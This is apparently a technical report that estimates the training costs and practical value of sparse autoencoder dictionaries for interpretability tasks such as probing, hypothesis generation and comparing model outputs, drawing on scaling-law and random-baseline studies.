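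HypotheSAEs also added to the findings of an earlier study, which had listed phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of those phrases alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74.

Statistical significance doesn't make a hypothesis valuable, though. Two of the findings were that Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy and that readers preferred headlines about surprise or shock. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the specific hypotheses as "more intuitive than surprising" and the main value as making this step of research more systematic and easier to scale. If a social scientist could have guessed most of the hypotheses in an afternoon, using the SAE saved only a few hours of work.

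The baselines also date from early 2025 and use GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer language models can read more examples at once and may propose better hypotheses. They would still cost more on large datasets if they had to judge every text against every hypothesis.

A researcher can also reuse one of these small SAEs for several questions about the same texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step works with any statistical model. The researcher could therefore look for party differences that remain after accounting for the year or the chamber of a speech, without training another SAE.

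### Comparing collections of text with a ready-made dictionary

Some datasets are too small to train a modest SAE. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids this problem by using an SAE that others have already trained on a language model's activations. It treats that earlier training, on outside text, as the step that generated the hypotheses, so the user needs data only to test them. Reuse matters here too, because someone still has to train the large SAE.

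Jiang and colleagues report savings for this approach too. Two of the paper's five authors, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote Google DeepMind's post on the poor results for harmful-intent detection. In one task, the team looked for ways in which one language model's replies differ from those of others. For each latent, they calculated the share of replies in which it was active and looked for large gaps between models. They had a language model summarise the most distinctive latents, then used another call to check the resulting claims against the replies. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other models.

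As a baseline, a language model read the replies to each prompt side by side, listed the differences, and then summarised or grouped its lists. The baseline used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method and found smaller differences on average.

The token count includes writing new descriptions for some latents but not training the SAE, which Goodfire had already done. The SAE has 65,536 latents at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. By the earlier formulas, training it on a billion tokens would cost about $130, mostly for running Llama. Describing all the latents at EleutherAI's prices would add $10 to $223.

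Jiang and colleagues' main comparison measures cost in tokens, so the break-even point depends on an assumed price. If the baseline costs $5 per comparison, the SAE method saves between $2.50 and $4.38, and the savings cover the cost of training the dictionary after roughly 30 to 140 comparisons. This estimate excludes the cost of running Llama over the replies, about 12 cents per million tokens. A laboratory that compares every new version of its model with the previous ones could make that many comparisons, but a team with one question would do better to download a dictionary or pay for the baseline.

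The saving grows when the same replies appear in several comparisons. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 comparisons, and each model appears in nine of them. The SAE method processes each model's replies once, whereas the baseline processes them nine times.

A ready-made dictionary may lack the concept the user needs. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents had descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire removed many harmful features before release. The harassment team's free dictionary might therefore be missing the latents the team needs. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the results depend on what the SAE learned from its training data, and that SAEs use more computation than ordinary embeddings. The third premise is only partly true, because a dictionary contains thousands of candidates but may not include the right one.

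### How often labels will be missing

Marks and the commenters under Smith and colleagues' post disagree about how much of this work will need interpretability. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases where no data can isolate the unwanted behaviour, but he attributes only about 35% of that value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He gives SHIFT as an example. He was impressed that it could remove a known bias without gender labels, but he isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such biases.

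The commenter who worried about the large up-front cost sees SAEs as one unsupervised technique among many, similar to clustering algorithms. In the commenter's experience, black-box methods, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, often explain its behaviour well enough. But the commenter adds that researchers may have chosen unsuitable tasks, and that black-box methods may stop being sufficient as models change. The commenter would therefore continue the research but try strong baselines on every new project.

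When a simple baseline does well, Marks lowers his estimates of how much SAEs contributed and how often anyone needs interpretability. He did so after both the auditing game and the biographies task. But those baselines were possible because the auditing game's training data could be searched and the biographies contained telltale words, so neither result shows what would happen without those features.

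The disagreement matters more for a suite of dictionaries than for a single one. Suppose black-box methods fail in one investigation out of ten, and a dictionary saves 20 hours of work each time they do (both numbers are invented). At $80 an hour, the average saving is $160 per investigation. A single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B would repay its cost, including naming, after two to four investigations. A suite on the scale of Gemma Scope, at about $90,000, would need more than 560 investigations.

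## Whether more training compute makes a dictionary more useful

The break-even numbers so far are calculated for a dictionary of fixed quality, but a laboratory can choose how much compute to use to train one. If ten times the compute produced much better detectors, a large up-front F would be easier to justify. If the detectors were no better, the laboratory should train the SAE that needs the least compute and still works.

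### Reconstruction and performance on tasks

More compute reliably improves reconstruction. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls along a smooth curve as SAEs get wider and train for longer. They also reported that several measures of latent quality generally improved with width, which gave researchers reason to expect larger dictionaries to be more useful.

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) gives more recent figures for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. It reports explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces. The last column is this report's estimate, using the earlier formula and GPU price.

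| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million | 1.28 billion | Cost of fitting at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | $1.40 |
| 32,000 | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | $2.90 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | $5.70 |
| 128,000 | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | $11.50 |

Collecting the activations for the largest budget adds about $12 at any dictionary width. Extra training tokens mainly help the wide dictionaries. Going from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised explained variance by 0.009 for the widest dictionary and by only 0.001 for the narrowest.

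Koriagin and colleagues fitted a curve to 96 training runs. D is the width, N is the number of activations (with repeats counted at a discount), and A and B are constants:

explained variance = 0.760 − A / D^0.486 − B / N^0.477

Doubling the width removes about 29% of the shortfall due to limited width, and doubling N removes about 28% of the shortfall due to limited data. If the curve holds beyond the tested range, neither can raise explained variance above 0.760 at this level of sparsity.

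Better reconstruction helps a user only if it also improves results on tasks. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites benchmark results in which task performance often levels off or falls as SAEs get wider. It suggests that the extra latents lower the training loss in ways that separate concepts less cleanly. Feature absorption would be an example. If a new latent for threats fires on threatening messages in place of the general harassment latent, the harassment latent becomes a worse detector, even though the reconstruction is as good as before.

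### A test of width and training tokens

In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire (a user name at Goodfire) directly tested how training compute affects probing. Goodfire shared the report, which has not been peer reviewed, in August 2026. The test used twelve SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose widths varied 16-fold and whose training token counts varied 8-fold. The scores are average AUROCs over 113 classification tasks.

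| Latents | 114 million tokens | 227 million | 455 million | 909 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| 131,072 | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.778 |
| 524,288 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.775 | 0.781 |

By the earlier formulas, the smallest of these SAEs cost about 46 cents to train and the largest about $21, including the cost of running Gemma. The largest scored 0.004 lower than the smallest. A probe on the raw activations scored 0.926.

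The smallest difference the benchmark can detect is 0.028, according to chanind-goodfire. Two runs with identical settings differed by 0.008, mostly because of the probes and not the SAEs. The benchmark could therefore miss a real improvement of 0.02, which would be larger than any lead SAE probes had over the baselines in the 46-dataset test by Kantamneni and colleagues. But even an improvement of 0.028 would close only about a fifth of the gap to the raw-activation probe.

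Part of that gap exists because the SAE probes used only one, two or five latents, while the raw-activation probe used all 2,304 dimensions. The results also cover only one layer of one small model. A probe with 128 latents, or a dictionary for a much larger model, might benefit more from extra training.

Other studies also found that larger dictionaries or more training data made little difference. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width mattered little for their probes, which used up to 128 latents on the larger Gemma 2 9B. Koriagin and colleagues found that sparse-probing accuracy hardly changed when they trained on more distinct activations. *Less is Enough* (2026), which uses an SAE to guide the writing of synthetic training data, reports stable task scores across dictionary sizes, with gains levelling off between about 65,000 and 131,000 latents. Training its SAE took 4.41 hours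 on four H100s, or about $35 at the assumed price. The paper describes this as a one-time cost that many tasks can share.

More text might still matter for rare concepts, which these benchmarks hardly test. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it is missing from U independent tokens is

(1 − p)^U

If a concept appears once in 100 million tokens, the chance that an SAE's training data contain no example of it is 82% with 20 million tokens and about 3 in a million with 1.28 billion. These figures assume that tokens are independent, which is not true of real text. An SAE can learn a concept only if it appears in the training data, and even then it may not. A laboratory that wants a dictionary for finding unexpected concepts therefore has a better reason to train on more text than the harassment team does.

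### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's performance depends on the directions it learns. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three versions that were partly random:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
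- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token (160 here). The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers built on the best one or five latents; guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, and checks that other facts stay the same.

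| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Language models could also describe the soft-frozen SAE's latents almost as accurately as the trained SAE's, with scores of about 0.87 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, and that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

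It is too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, because no single baseline comes close on both probing and editing. The summary compares the trained SAE with the frozen decoder on probing but with the soft-frozen decoder on editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing.

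The editing scores outside layer 12 are hard to interpret. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so probably none of the edits worked well.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if the direction of at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction. In the first version of the paper, they reported 9% recovery. In the revised version, presented at ICML 2026, they reported 7% to 9% for three of the four SAE designs and 43% for TopK. All four designs explained about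 71% of the variance.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered three. The choice of design can therefore matter far more than the training budget, at least on synthetic data. On Gemma's activations, TopK had no such advantage over its random versions.

### What the near-tie implies about training compute

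The partly random SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens as the ordinary ones. Freezing the decoder saves only the computation of its weight gradients, roughly a sixth of the fitting compute by the earlier formula. So the close results suggest that learning the decoder's directions added little on these tests, but they don't show that a team could skip most of the training.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for a detector, because a detector uses the latents' values but not the decoder. In the frozen-decoder versions, the encoder was still trained, so it could learn to detect harassment. By this report's calculation from the published scores, one-latent probes with a frozen random encoder kept 61% to 80% of the trained SAE's accuracy above chance, depending on the model, layer and design. Training the encoder therefore contributed the other 20% to 39%. The accuracy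 that remIained without encoder training may come largely from choosing the best of tens of thousands of latents, since some will match a concept by luck.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) goes further and builds a dictionary without any training. Its 16,000 directions come from the unembedding matrix, the part of a language model that turns its final activations into a score for each possible next token. In a probing test on Gemma 3 4B, this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's accuracy above chance, and it matched the SAE when the probes used 50 latents. Its F is close to zero because building it requires no text and no runs of the model. However, the test classified whole documents, and directions that correspond to words probably do well when a document's vocabulary indicates its class.

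Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Korznikov and colleagues. The closest is the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which notes that random dictionaries are worse than trained ones at controlling a specific behaviour by editing a few latents. Training may therefore help more with precise edits than with probing.

The survey also describes a study of models trained on chess games, where researchers know the true state of the board. SAEs trained on such a model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a model with random weights. Linear probes scored 0.98. The SAEs had clearly captured something the model had learned, but the probes captured more of it.

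This difference can disappear when there is no known answer to check against. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights had latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. The version listed for ICLR 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits this finding to "many settings". A lab therefore can't justify a larger training budget by high interpretability scores alone.

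In a synthetic experiment, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a trained TopK SAE's decoder sped up a slower method of learning a dictionary, a benefit that the SAE's own results didn't show. When the slower method started from the decoder instead of a random dictionary, its score for recovering the true features began at 0.87 rather than 0.30, and it reached 0.94 within five rounds rather than about 50. Both starting points eventually gave the same result.

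### Cheaper ways to train

Smith and colleagues proposed giving up some quality for a lower F. The Goodfire results suggest that the sacrifice could be small for probes on a few latents, since the SAE trained with the least compute used about a forty-fifth as much as the one trained with the most, with no detectable loss. A laboratory can also reduce training compute without making the SAE smaller.

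Storing numbers less precisely can reduce the memory and time needed to train an SAE. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight, known as the optimizer state. Storing the weights in 16 bits and the optimizer state in 8, instead of 32 bits for everything, reduced memory for an SAE with 262,144 latents from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and made training 1.41 times as fast. Any effect on probing was too small to detect. With 4-bit optimizer state, probing got measurably worse, and training an SAE with a million latents needed more memory than with 8-bit state because of how the software handles the compressed numbers.

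For the $155 Gemma 2 9B dictionary, a 1.41-fold speedup would save at most $18, because it affects only the fitting. The saving is probably smaller, since the assumed GPU speed already reflects 16-bit arithmetic. The larger benefit is that a wide SAE fits on a single GPU. chanind-goodfire trained one with 1,048,576 latents for 200 steps on an H100, combining low precision with a method that recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. At the measured speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours and cost $53, but nobody has tested the quality of an SAE trained this way at that width.

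Low precision caused large errors on rare tokens with unusually large activations. In Gemma 2 2B, activations at the start of a text are about 14 times their usual size, and the SAEs had not trained on them. On these tokens, SAEs trained with 8-bit optimizer state had 23 times the reconstruction error of a full-precision SAE. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random to preserve small updates on average, reduced this to 2.1 times and added less than 2% to the training time.

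A harassment detector that reads only the last token would be unaffected, and one that takes each latent's highest value over a conversation could skip the first token. But the 113 classification tasks did not reveal the problem, so a team that trains in low precision should test for it separately. In one test of SAEs with learned thresholds, low precision also raised the number of active latents per token from 17 to 70. Keeping the thresholds' optimizer state in full precision largely prevented this increase in a smaller test with a single training run.

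Reusing activations can save more money than low precision. Besides sharing one collection run between several SAEs, a laboratory can collect a smaller set and train on it repeatedly. Koriagin and colleagues found that this reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 while lowering explained variance by less than 0.005. If C_gen is the cost of generating one activation, C_SAE the cost of training on it, N the number of training steps counted in tokens and U the number of distinct activations, the total falls from N × (C_gen + C_SAE) to

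U × C_gen + N × C_SAE

Koriagin and colleagues' widest SAE needed 160 million distinct activations for 1.28 billion training tokens. If the same holds for the Gemma 2 9B example, training its 131,072 latents this way would cost about $12 instead of $155. Most of the reduction comes from using 1.28 billion tokens instead of 8 billion. That change alone would lower the cost to about $25, even without reusing activations. The estimate applies a result from single runs on Llama to another model, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time.

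The third method avoids end-to-end training, which trains the SAE to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. End-to-end training requires running the whole model twice and computing gradients through it for every batch. Karvonen estimates that it can take up to 48 times as much language-model compute as ordinary training of six SAEs on shared activations at a middle layer.

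By the earlier formulas, full end-to-end training of the $155 dictionary would cost about $880. Karvonen's short fine-tune, which uses the end-to-end objective only for the last 25 million tokens, would add about $3 to the cost of ordinary training. On Gemma 2 2B, the short fine-tune preserved the model's predictions at least as well as full end-to-end training, except in the sparsest SAE, which had 20 active latents per token.

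The fine-tune made SAEs of the older ReLU design better at sparse probing and the editing test but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. A team has good reason to spend the $3 if it wants to trace computations through a model, but for a harassment detector it should compare results before and after the fine-tune.

### Where a cheaper dictionary changes the answer

By the earlier formula, a lower F reduces the break-even number only where the SAE already gives a net gain on each task.

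The table applies the cheaper training to four earlier comparisons. For classification and steering, the $12 dictionary replaces the $155 one. For comparing collections of text, the training cost falls from about $130 to $28, assuming that 160 million distinct activations are also enough for the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. All figures are original estimates. The last two rows include the cost of naming the latents and assume that the SAE's results are as good as the alternative's.

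| Use of the SAE | Net gain per task | Break-even before | Break-even after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probe instead of a linear probe, same labels | None or negative | Never | Never |
| Steering latent with a strength search instead of LoRA | Negative | Never | Never |
| Described latent instead of 144 human labels | $14.40 | 13–42 concepts | 3–32 concepts |
| Comparing collections of text | $2.50–$4.38 | 30–140 comparisons | 9–100 comparisons |

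The upper ends of the ranges fall less because cheaper training doesn't reduce the cost of naming, which now exceeds the $12 spent on training. A team that needs descriptions could save more by training a narrower dictionary, although the team would have fewer concepts to search.
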